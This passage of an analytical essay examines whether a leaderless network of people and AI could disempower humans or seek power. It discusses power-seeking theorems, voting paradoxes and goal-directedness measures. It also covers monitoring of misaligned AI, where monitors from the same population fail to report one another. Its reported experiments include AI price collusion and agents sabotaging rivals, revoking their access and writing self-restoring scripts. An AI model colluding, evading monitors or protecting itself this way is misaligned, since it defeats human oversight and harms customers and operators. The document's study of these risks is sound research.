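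A platform that earns money from every click loses income when a challenge is fully relaxed. If video makers spend their earnings on more videos, the network will also have more videos to recommend. Measuring benefit by revenue instead would favour whoever can pay, so a link to someone who urgently needs help but has no money would weaken.

There is some reason to think real platforms work like this. Schneider writes that social media companies maximise profit by showing people as much emotional material as possible, because this keeps them on the platform longer. Kulveit and colleagues say that recommendation algorithms have already made online content increasingly addictive. We can't tell from these remarks how many useful links disappear as a result. People also leave services that annoy them, and a platform that sells subscriptions may have good reason to solve its users' problems. But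 the example does show that a network can lack a central goal and still be bad at meeting people's needs.

### How far competition protects people

Competition also disperses power. A company with strong rivals can't easily rule the world. If several AI systems compete to work with people, they may also offer better terms.

In Mohseni's model this raises people's share, but never above 1 − θ. People also compete with one another. If several groups can supply what an AI needs, each has to accept a low offer or lose the deal to another. Competition may therefore prevent a dictatorship and still leave people with very little.

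Law and consumer choice are also forms of selection. In the example of the 100 companies, a tax that cut the giant's growth from 10 to 2 per cent would remove its advantage. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication relies on the same idea.

Mohseni works out how strong this kind of selection has to be. Suppose an aligned AI, one that shares people's goals to some degree, leaves them a share x of its resources, while a misaligned one keeps everything. Each type grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors detect a misaligned system with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The misaligned type spreads whenever:

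σ × q < x

If aligned systems leave people 20 per cent of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30 per cent of theirs, a misaligned system's expected loss is 15 per cent. That is less than an aligned system gives up, so misaligned systems still have the advantage. If the monitors caught 80 per cent of them, the expected loss would be 24 per cent and the misaligned type would die out. Sanctions here include customers leaving a product and developers withdrawing it, so selection can help people as well as harm them.

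The result is less secure if the monitors are AI systems from the same population and the misaligned ones never report each other. With the figures above, the misaligned type would still die out if it started below one sixth of the population, but it would take over if it started above that. Mohseni therefore recommends taking monitors from outside the population they watch.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to shape the competition. They would keep markets for AI agents separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have people check what agents do before it affects the outside world. They would add reputation systems, safety requirements for individual agents, monitoring and regulation. These measures take time and money, so countries could attract business by relaxing their rules, as in Critch's story. They will work only if enough countries adopt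 them or if unsafe companies can't serve customers in the countries that do.

### Criticism of the disempowerment thesis

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that culture has had to keep people productive, and that cultural change becomes more worrying if AI makes their work unnecessary. But he thinks the convincing versions of the scenario depend on misaligned AI or on a small group of people gaining too much power. If AI systems faithfully managed people's investments, those people could live on the income even if nobody would pay them to work.

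This is a serious objection for people with investments. Those without any would depend on taxes and benefits, and even shareholders need courts and police to protect their property. If the state no longer needed either group, both would have to trust it more than they do now. Formal ownership also doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends the money it collects.

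English kings noticed that they were losing power, however. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more generally that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. He argues that these accounts include only feedback loops that make the danger worse, when alarm about AI could also lead people to organise against it.

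Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, film and television writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. He expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry for a living and people who lose their jobs to it. He also expects results to differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions are very different. This counts against the prediction of Kulveit and colleagues that the loss of human influence would be worldwide and permanent.

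Jedlička is right that the transition would probably not be smooth, but resistance doesn't always succeed. He says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He thinks the protests could grow, partly because AI threatens highly skilled workers who may be better at organising. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it. People would therefore have a much better chance if they acted while employers and governments still needed them.

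### Drift and planning

Drift also differs from planning, because competitive pressure favours whatever gains resources now, even when giving up an advantage today would bring a larger one later. A paperclip machine, by contrast, might cooperate for years and then attack once it expected to win. In the example of the 100 companies, anyone who looked at the growth rates could see what was coming, and the economy as a whole wouldn't hide those rates or devise a way around a new tax.

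Companies and AI agents can plan even if the leaderless system they belong to can't, and those that defeat inconvenient laws will have more resources for the next dispute. The system could therefore behave as though it had foresight because selection had favoured members with foresight. But those members might still disagree, which would limit what they could achieve together.

Preventing this drift would still leave the danger from a single system. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), competition among many systems and optimisation by one agent can each independently lead to the same result, in which people keep formal authority that no longer has any force.

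## Whether power-seeking requires a single utility function

The argument that a global brain would be harmless assumes that only a central utility function produces a drive for power. The example of the 100 companies counts against this, because their economy tends to expand without having a utility function. But nothing in that example seeks power as a means to some other goal, which was the original worry. Several researchers have tried to prove when systems do this.

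### How often it pays to stay switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, while a person who can't move has very little power. The paper measures the power of a position by averaging how well an agent could do from there across all possible goals.

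A kitchen robot could let its owner switch it off, or it could stay on and make tea, coffee or soup, with time for only one. The robot cares only about how the day ends, and we have no idea which of the four endings it prefers. We can represent our ignorance by giving each ending an independent random reward between 0 and 1, which makes each equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the endings require the robot to stay on, so staying on is best for three goals in four.

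It also gives the robot more power. If the owner switches it off, it gets whatever reward that ending happens to carry, which is 1/2 on average. If it stays on, it can choose the best of three endings. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is on average

n ÷ (n + 1)

so with three endings the robot can expect 3/4.

The three-in-four result doesn't require independent rewards. Any goal that makes "off" the best ending can be rearranged into three goals for which staying on is best. For example, if a goal gives 10 points for off, 5 for tea, 2 for coffee and 0 for soup, we can swap the 10 points with those for tea, coffee or soup. As long as we have no reason to think the original goal is more likely than these rearrangements, the odds that staying on is best are three to one.

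Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if the futures left open by one choice include a copy of those left open by another, at least as many goals favour the first choice as the second. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems are about keeping options open.

### Systems that don't maximise anything

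The robot so far always picks the ending with the highest reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that power-seeking doesn't require this. The system only has to be "retargetable", which in the kitchen means that whenever its settings lead it to "off", other settings would lead it to tea, coffee or soup instead. In one of the paper's examples, which works like a dial with six positions, the robot would let its owner switch it off at position 1 and would stay on at the other five. Even a robot that picks an ending at random counts as retargetable, since it stays on three times out of four. The result doesn't apply to a robot that lets its owner switch it off whatever its settings are, because that robot isn't retargetable.

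The same reasoning extends to groups of people. Suppose a thousand people vote on how the robot's day should end, and the ending with the most votes wins. If "off" wins, then swapping "off" and "tea" on every ballot would make tea win, and likewise for coffee and soup. Leaving ties aside, every set of ballots that ends with the robot off has three counterparts that end with it on. The voters may want different things, and nobody has to work out a utility function for the group.

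In this formal sense, power-seeking doesn't require a single utility function. Turner and Tadepalli expect learning systems to become more retargetable as they become more useful, and a network meant to help everyone with whatever they need seems about as retargetable as a system can be.

But the conclusion is also much weaker. The robot that picks at random makes no effort to stay on, so it won't lock the kitchen door if its owner reaches for the switch, as Russell's coffee robot might. Knowing that a system's settings could have been different isn't enough to predict that it will try to overcome obstacles.

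### Conditions that a network may not meet

The argument that a standalone superintelligence would seek power usually assumes a single decision-maker that has stable preferences, plans ahead and has a real prospect of gaining power. Each of these conditions could fail in a network of people and machines.

Turner (2022) thinks AI could be dangerous without a single decision-maker. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical world in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention the way Facebook does. People can't get rid of these systems, and humanity has effectively lost control of its future. The thesis's theorems about power cover only one decision-maker at a time, so they can't be used to estimate how likely such a world is.

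Preferences may also depend on the situation. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, considers AI systems whose choices we can explain only with several rankings and a rule for when each applies. An assistant might put privacy before speed at a hospital and speed before privacy at a bank. Perrier notes that an observer can often combine such rankings into a larger one that includes the context, but then a lot depends on who controls the context. Preferences that vary with context don't rule out hoarding either, because money would be useful to the assistant in both places.

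Challenge propagation involves no planning, since no agent strengthens a link today in case the network needs it in ten years. The network itself is therefore unlikely to scheme over the long term, though its members still can.

The prospect of gaining power matters most in the philosopher Christian Tarsney's analysis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and with what probability. Tarsney proves that if a choice widens this range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, it serves practically every goal. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say in general which option gives more power.

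Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first of two positions, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that objects to only one outcome will prefer the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, to the second, where its chance of avoiding it is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. If we don't know which kind of agent we have, we can't predict which position it will try to reach.

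Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. It may be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power and trying to get it is risky. The global brain resembles both cases. Each member has to deal with billions of others, but the network includes everybody, so it would have no outside rivals if it ever acted as one agent.

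### Being useful and being pursued

Thorstad objects to an earlier step in the argument. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So something can be useful for a wide range of goals even if a wide range of agents won't pursue it. Even people who do pursue money or influence usually stop far short of world domination, and an argument for catastrophe works only if agents would go that far.

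Thorstad also objects to counting options. Suppose the robot's owner sends it to a cupboard instead of switching it off, and it can spend the night there counting sheep, goats or any of eight other animals. Ten of the thirteen possible endings are then in the cupboard, so the same argument that implied the robot would stay in the kitchen implies that it will go to the cupboard without resisting. Thorstad calls his version of this case "Dreamland". If the robot would go, engineers have an easy way to prevent resistance. If it wouldn't, because counting goats is much the same as counting sheep, then the number of options was already a poor guide to behaviour.

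His most damaging objection is that real goals aren't random rearrangements of one another. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a person with a reasonable upbringing likely to harm her. The likelihood depends on how an agent came to have its values, which the theorems don't model, so they can't by themselves support a forecast about real AI systems. The objection doesn't apply to Russell's coffee robot argument, because Russell starts from a definite goal and shows that it gives the robot a reason to protect itself.

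The bank example resembles Heylighen's claim that an agent's many values restrain one another. But Thorstad has both the wish for money and the scruples, so he weighs them against each other whenever he makes a decision. In a network, one member may want the money while another has the scruples, and the scruples then protect the bank only if the second member can stop the first. Varied goals in the global brain are therefore a less reliable restraint than varied values in one person.

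### A group with no consistent goal

Conflicting goals might also leave a network with no direction. Suppose Mia, Noor and Omar share a data centre and have to choose a project for it. They can look for a malaria vaccine, improve weather forecasts or translate ancient books.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Vaccine | Forecasts | Translations |
| Noor | Forecasts | Translations | Vaccine |
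| Omar | Translations | Vaccine | Forecasts |

Mia and Omar prefer the vaccine to the forecasts, so the vaccine wins that vote two to one. Mia and Noor prefer the forecasts to the translations. But Noor and Omar prefer the translations to the vaccine, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because it would have to give the vaccine a higher number than the forecasts, the forecasts a higher number than the translations, and the translations a higher number than the vaccine. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

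This is just what the global brain's defenders have in mind, a group whose members all know what they want but which has no consistent goal of its own. Yet the three may still agree about power. Suppose they give up voting on projects and draw lots every year. With one data centre, the project they draw has a 40 per cent chance of success, and with two it has an 80 per cent chance. Each of them values a success at 3 points if it is their first choice, 2 if it is their second and 1 if it is their third, and a failure is worth nothing. Each member's expected benefit is then:

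- with one data centre: (3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3 × 0.4 = 0.8
- with two data centres: (3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3 × 0.8 = 1.6

All three will vote for the second data centre. They would also vote against closing the first, since that would leave them with nothing. They can't agree on what the network is for, but they all want it to keep running and have more resources. These are two of the instrumental goals that theorists expect a standalone superintelligence to have.

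Different numbers can reverse the result of this illustration. If each member considered their third choice harmful and valued its success at −6, the average value of a success would be (3 + 2 − 6) ÷ 3, or −1/3. All three would then vote against a second data centre because it would make matters worse for each of them.

Thorstad's distinction between what is useful and what is pursued also applies to groups. If the second data centre costs the equivalent of 1.5 points of benefit, each member would be willing to pay a third of that, since 0.5 points buys an extra 0.8. But no member would pay the full cost alone, and each may wait for the others to pay first. Leonard likewise points out in *Collective Intelligence as a Public Good* that tension between individual and group interests may affect how much collective intelligence a group can achieve. Wanting more resources would become a drive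 to get them only if the network could collect contributions from its members.

Members may also want the resources for themselves. If Mia controlled both data centres, she would work only on the vaccine and could expect 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points instead of 1.6. Noor and Omar are in the same position, so each of the three has a reason to try to take over and to stop the others from doing so.

The lack of a group goal can even give them a further reason to fight, over who sets the agenda. Suppose they go back to voting on two projects at a time, with the winner facing the third. If they first vote between the vaccine and the forecasts, the vaccine wins and then loses to the translations, which are Omar's first choice. Mia and Noor could each get their own first choice with a different order, so all three would like to set the agenda, but only one of them can.

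Tarsney notes that people don't always have to compete for power. If several friends are ordering a pizza and would all go along with any suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Mia, Noor and Omar are less easy-going, so they may block one another so effectively that the network never grows, or one of them may end up running it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A better voting rule might seem to be the cure for such cycles. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how little there is to hope for. Suppose a rule has to turn every possible combination of individual rankings, over three or more options, into one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

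1. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
3. There is no dictator, a member whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow's theorem doesn't prove that a leaderless network can't have a utility function. It applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and real groups may never produce the ones that cause inconsistency. If people are choosing a budget, for example, and each of them prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, majority votes don't cycle. The global brain may be closer to this case than its defenders would like. According to a reply in the discussion of the 2014 talk *Towards a Global Brain*, needs in the model differ from agent to agent but "tend to be variations around the most common default". The more alike these needs are, the easier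 it is for a network to have a consistent ranking.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the group uses only rankings, not how strongly people feel. If we add up points instead, each project is worth 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 to Mia, Noor and Omar together. The group is then indifferent between the three projects, which doesn't help them choose but is consistent. Adding up everybody's benefit, as the challenge propagation model does, therefore avoids Arrow's result, provided that the points mean the same for everyone.

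The theorem is also consistent with a group wanting power. All three members prefer two data centres to one, so any rule that meets the first condition must rank the larger network above the smaller one.

### Judgements that most members reject

The members of a group sometimes agree on too little to explain what the group does. *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, develops an account of group agents, which are collectives that form their own judgements and aims and act on them. The puzzle behind this account resembles Condorcet's but concerns beliefs.

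Suppose three directors have agreed to automate a warehouse if, and only if, the software is reliable and the savings will cover the cost.

| | Is the software reliable? | Will the savings cover the cost? | Automate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director is consistent, but majority votes accept both reasons for automating and reject the conclusion. A board that has to defend its decisions to shareholders or a court must resolve this inconsistency. One remedy is to vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow. The company then automates the warehouse even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

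Asking the directors about automation and counting their answers would not have revealed the company's judgement. List and Pettit hold that all of a company's judgements still depend on what its members think and how they have organised themselves, so they don't infer that it has a mind independent of its members. But the company's judgement on an issue doesn't depend only on the members' views on that issue. If the company keeps its judgements consistent over time and acts on them, they regard it as an agent in its own right.

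A group agent could therefore pursue resources that most of its members don't want it to pursue. But it needs procedures for reaching judgements and for noticing when a new judgement conflicts with an old one. Company boards and courts have these procedures, but the billions of people in Heylighen's network have none for the network as a whole, so the account fits many members of the global brain better than the global brain itself. That could change if the universal protocol he wants for offer networks were also used to decide what the network as a whole should believe and do.

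### Whether total benefit is a utility function

Challenge propagation defines a number for the whole network, the total benefit B. B ranks networks as a central utility function would, placing one with 95 units of benefit above one with 20, but a utility function must also describe what the system acts to bring about. A thermometer gives every state of a room a number, but unlike a thermostat, it does nothing to warm the room when the number falls.

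Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, make the same separation in different terms. They distinguish a "world utility", a function that rates the whole system, from the private utilities that individual agents pursue. They write that a capitalist economy has no world utility of its own. An economist can use average gross domestic product as one to rate the economy from outside, but the people in it pursue their personal goals.

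In the apple example, Ana's link to Ben weakened when he only passed her apples on to Chloe. If the network acted to increase B, the total benefit, that link would have grown stronger. B often rises in the model, but when it conflicts with the receiver's gain, the links change according to the receiver's gain. B is therefore a quantity that an observer measures, and Heylighen's side is right that the model has no central utility function.

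Engineers could give the network a single utility function without putting anyone in charge. Wolpert and Tumer study how to choose private rewards so that agents who pursue them also raise the world utility, with little or no central control. They report early successes in artificial problems such as routing packets of data. A post on AIhub presents an incentive mechanism for a self-organising society of simple learning agents and proves that it can make the society optimise a collective objective. Among Ana's friends, a delivery of cider from Chloe to Ben would already provide part of the needed reward. If every go-between received the right reward, the links would depend on the total, and the network would act to increase B even though none of its members aimed to do so.

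Operators could get a similar effect more crudely by trying out different settings, as Busseniers did in her simulations, and keeping those with the highest total benefit. This is harmless in a simulation, but in a real network every member who leaves takes their benefit out of the total, even if they are happier elsewhere. Operators who kept whatever raised the total could end up with settings that make it hard to leave, even if they never decided to retain members.

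## What experiments show about goals in leaderless groups

If a network can end up keeping its members without anyone deciding that it should, researchers need a way to tell whether keeping them is an aim or a side effect. The two can look alike. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions small code-hosting websites that went offline because many AI crawlers were competing to download training data from them. The traffic looked like a deliberate attack. But if a site's owner had bought a faster server, attackers would have sent more requests until the site failed again, whereas the crawlers would presumably have finished sooner.

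### How to tell that a system has a goal

Heylighen's own test also depends on what a system does after a disturbance. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022), he argues that a system can have a goal without conscious intention. The signs are that it reaches the same end from different starting points, by different routes, and despite being pushed off course. He explains these signs by treating a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, meaning that the system must keep using energy to stay there. A marble at the bottom of a bowl doesn't qualify because it uses no energy to stay in place, but a swimmer holding her position in a current does, as long as the current isn't too strong for her.

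A candle flame that straightens up after a draught also seems to pass Heylighen's test, although he denies that flames strive for anything. *A Matter of Time* (2026) reserves agency in the strong sense for systems that anticipate, and a system can return to a state that keeps it going without anticipating anything. Passing the test therefore shows that a system has an as-if goal, but not that it can plan.

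MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a score for how much Dennett's intentional stance improves an observer's predictions. In their example, a mouse has a block of cheese either to its left or to its right, and it walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes can predict each move with 80 per cent confidence. An observer who assumes nothing has to give each direction 50 per cent. The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two observers gave to the mouse's actual moves:

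0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores about 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the position of the cheese predicts their moves equally well. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

How goal-directed a system appears depends heavily on what researchers measure. If they look only at the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, since they can always invent a utility function that rewards those exact actions. They need to look at effects on the world, preferably ones that are hard to bring about. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to reach a goal in a small grid next to a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even the best possible behaviour scored lower, because success had become weaker evidence of trying. By the same reasoning,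 if almost anything people do online makes the global brain bigger, its growth is poor evidence that it aims to grow.

One of their theorems shows that if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. Researchers might therefore detect a distant aim early. To calculate the goal-directedness score, though, they have to try out other ways of behaving in the same environment as well as watch the system.

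Behaviour can also mislead, because a system may have a goal it is too weak to reach. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model as it moved through mazes. From the internal activity they decoded a rough map and several of the model's planned moves. When a locked door blocked its way, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Apparently, something that is usually a means to an end can attract a model even when it serves no purpose. Nobody could inspect the global brain this way, since most of its inner workings are in people's heads.

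Groups also make goal-directedness harder to measure. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) add a second mouse to the example. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse may take that into account. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that goal-directedness scores only measure how well a chosen model fits a system, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A model that fits well would still help people predict how a network will respond when they try to change it.

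Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid some of this difficulty by treating the whole group as one agent and checking whether the resulting predictions come true. They first apply the idea to a common AI design with two parts. The critic only estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at the reward, but the researchers prove that the two together act as a single agent that does.

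They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. For comparison, they also made predictions that ignored the change.

| How a country decides | Error if each country is treated as one agent | Error if the change is ignored |
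|---|---|---|
| Payments give citizens a reason to vote honestly | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The countries behaved very much like single agents under the first two rules but not under the third, although the citizens were the same. So whether a crowd has a goal may depend on how its members' choices are combined, which fits List and Pettit's emphasis on how a group organises itself. However, the citizens in this simulation were perfectly rational, and the researchers left tests on groups of language models for later.

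### Ant colonies

Ants offer some of the clearest evidence that a group can have consistent preferences without a leader. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) had *Temnothorax* ants choose between two nest sites that were hard to rank, and added an unattractive third site as a decoy. The decoy should not have affected the choice between the other two, but single ants switched their preference because of it, while whole colonies kept theirs. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a similar experiment with 26 colonies, which split about equally between two nests. Adding a decoy, such as a copy of one nest made worse by a brighter interior, did not affect their choices.

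A colony can do this because no ant has to compare all the sites, and an ant that has never seen the decoy can't be confused by it. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, each ant involved may know only one site, and those that like a site recruit others to it, who can then recruit more.

Recruitment can turn a small difference between sites into a clear decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one ant finds site A and another finds site B. A is slightly better, so the number of ants there grows by 60 per cent an hour, compared with 40 per cent at B. After ten hours there are about 110 ants at A and 29 at B. But if the ants had found B three hours before A, B would still be ahead by 15 ants to 10 five hours after the discovery of A. Recruitment can therefore also amplify an accident, such as which site the ants find first.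 This may be part of the reason why single ants do better than colonies at easy choices, which Sasaki and Pratt later found, according to National Geographic.

Mia, Noor and Omar each had consistent preferences, but the group they formed did not. Individual ants had inconsistent preferences, yet their colony's were consistent. The ant result should worry anyone who hopes that a leaderless network will be too muddled to have particular goals.

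The experiments show a consistent group preference. We could even describe an ant colony's search for a nest as self-preservation, since the colony needs shelter to survive. Natural selection has shaped how ants choose nests over millions of years, so the results are compatible with Heylighen's view that drives come from evolution. We can't infer from them whether a network without that history would develop drives.

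### Conventions among language models

Language models allow a better test, because researchers can assemble a group that has never evolved as a group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment with such a group. In each round, two agents picked at random from a population of 24 each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games, but nobody told it that it belonged to a population.

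All the populations came to agree on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took at most about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing from the whole alphabet.

The agents coordinated without a leader, but the game encouraged them to. Each was told to earn as many points as possible, and matching was how to earn them. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes an experiment without such an incentive. Each of 25 agents controlled a small part of a shared picture, could see the rest, and was asked only to do something together with the others. The agents produced elaborate patterns and explained them at length, but the patterns never combined into a common design.

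Ashery and colleagues' more surprising result was that a population could favour a letter for which its agents had no initial preference. When agents based on Llama 3.1 could choose only between Q and M, they picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is too close to half to indicate a preference. Yet their populations favoured M. The bias appeared only once the agents had something to remember, so testing each agent before its first game would not have revealed it. An agent that had first played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next time in 85 per cent of cases. An agent with the same history but with the letters swapped chose Q in only 45 per cent.

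The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. When Llama 3.1 agents started out agreeing on the less popular letter, they switched to the other one even without any added agents.

These populations come close to passing Heylighen's test, since they reached the same end from different starting points and some resisted considerable disturbance. A population's tendency towards M is a stable as-if goal, even though no agent was instructed to prefer M. But it is a very limited goal, because M earned no more points than Q, and using it didn't bring the population any resources or help it last longer.

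The minority result may matter more for the global brain. In this experiment, a few stubborn members could sometimes redirect everyone else, which is some evidence against the assumption that a network without a leader is hard to take over because there is nobody to capture or bribe. However, the models are now several generations old. Each population also consisted of copies of one model that met at random, whereas people have friends, enemies and reasons to care which convention wins.

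### Programs that set prices

A convention about prices can move money from customers to sellers. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs didn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its price too. Both then gradually returned to the high price.

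Two competing shops can each keep their prices high purely out of self-interest, without any agreement. Suppose each earns €100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €160 that day, but a price war follows in which it earns only €50 a day for three days. Over the four days it earns €310 instead of €400.

Groups of language models can apparently collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers several experiments on groups of its Claude models and lists collusion among the problems. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the research, explains that competing agents reached collusive prices through public signals even when they couldn't talk to one another directly.

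The high price in Calvano's simulations is a more substantial as-if goal than the letter M. The group returned to that price after a disturbance, and charging it brought in more money at the customers' expense. But the programs were already seeking profit for their own firms, so the pursuit of resources didn't originate at the level of the group. The end of price competition did. Rival AI systems may likewise stop competing without anyone having planned it, which matters for the hope that they will keep one another in check.

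### Teams of AI agents

Recent experiments have used far more capable agents, often in larger teams. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale, but people assigned this team its task.

Anthropic gave another team more freedom in how it did its task. The company asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and let them talk to one another on a forum. With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. These totals overstate the team's advantage, because it produced about four times as much output and searched parts of the software that the separate agents hadn't been asked to search. Where both searched, the cost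 per flaw was about the same. But the team decided for itself where to look, and its members developed their own tools and specialities. They divided up the work much as Heylighen's model of challenge propagation would predict, in pursuit of an aim that Anthropic had set.

Groups of agents often work together less well than John, Ann and their colleagues in Heylighen's imaginary office, who had no trouble combining what they knew. 冷眸 recounts that when Anthropic spread the relevant facts among several agents, most groups had trouble combining them. Even the best group picked the right option only about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or ordering food for a group. In all four simulated settings, the users as a group got worse results when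 each had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Larger teams tended to stall, and some agents overrode other users' requests. When agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating the priorities clearly improved the results.

These failures weaken the case that a leaderless network will become superintelligent, but they also make such a network less frightening, because a group that can't manage a simple task like ordering lunch is unlikely to pursue power. The failures may not last, though, since developers have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

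Individual agents have already shown some of the behaviour that worries people. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Only one version could run in the end, and at first the agents didn't know about one another. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes how the agents shut down one another's programs, took away one another's access and wrote scripts that restored themselves after a rival deleted them. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents removed their harmful scripts, apologised and asked a human to step in.

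The agents behaved rather like Russell's coffee robot, protecting their work to finish a task. But as a group, the three had no aim that this served, and their fighting kept the program from working properly. With Mythos 5, the agents usually handed the decision back to a person, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a network that protects itself from people.

*Human Values Matter* (2026) found something similar in larger communities of agents. GPT-5 searched the agents' logs for seven types of behaviour, including power-seeking and self-preservation, and found examples of all seven. One agent threatened another to get its resources and attacked as soon as the other refused. How often these behaviours occurred depended partly on the agents' values. GPT-5 may have labelled as power-seeking what a person would consider only a move in a game. The labels also describe what individual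 agents did to one another, and ambition in individual agents doesn't imply that the community as a whole has any.

### What a test of the group's own aims would need

None of these experiments shows a leaderless group seeking resources or protecting itself as a group in ways that its members' own aims don't already explain. This behavior matters most to the fear that a global brain would develop a drive for power, and there is no direct evidence for it. There is none against it either, because these experiments weren't designed to look for it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, for example, had models write strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude, so the researchers supplied the motives. Even *Worse Together* provides little evidence about groups that mix real people with AI, because its users were simulated.

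Researchers could test whether a leaderless group has a goal of its own by having 200 agents share a stream of jobs and a supply of computing time. Links between agents would strengthen whenever they proved useful, and each agent would get the same reward however much computing time the group had. The researchers would then halve the supply and see whether the group found ways to restore it. If it did, they could replace every agent and keep only the links and shared records. If the new agents also restored the supply, in ways their predecessors had never used, the goal would seem to lie in how the group was organised. The experiment would also test the claim by Lenartowicz and her colleagues that a social system can outlast the wishes of everyone in it.

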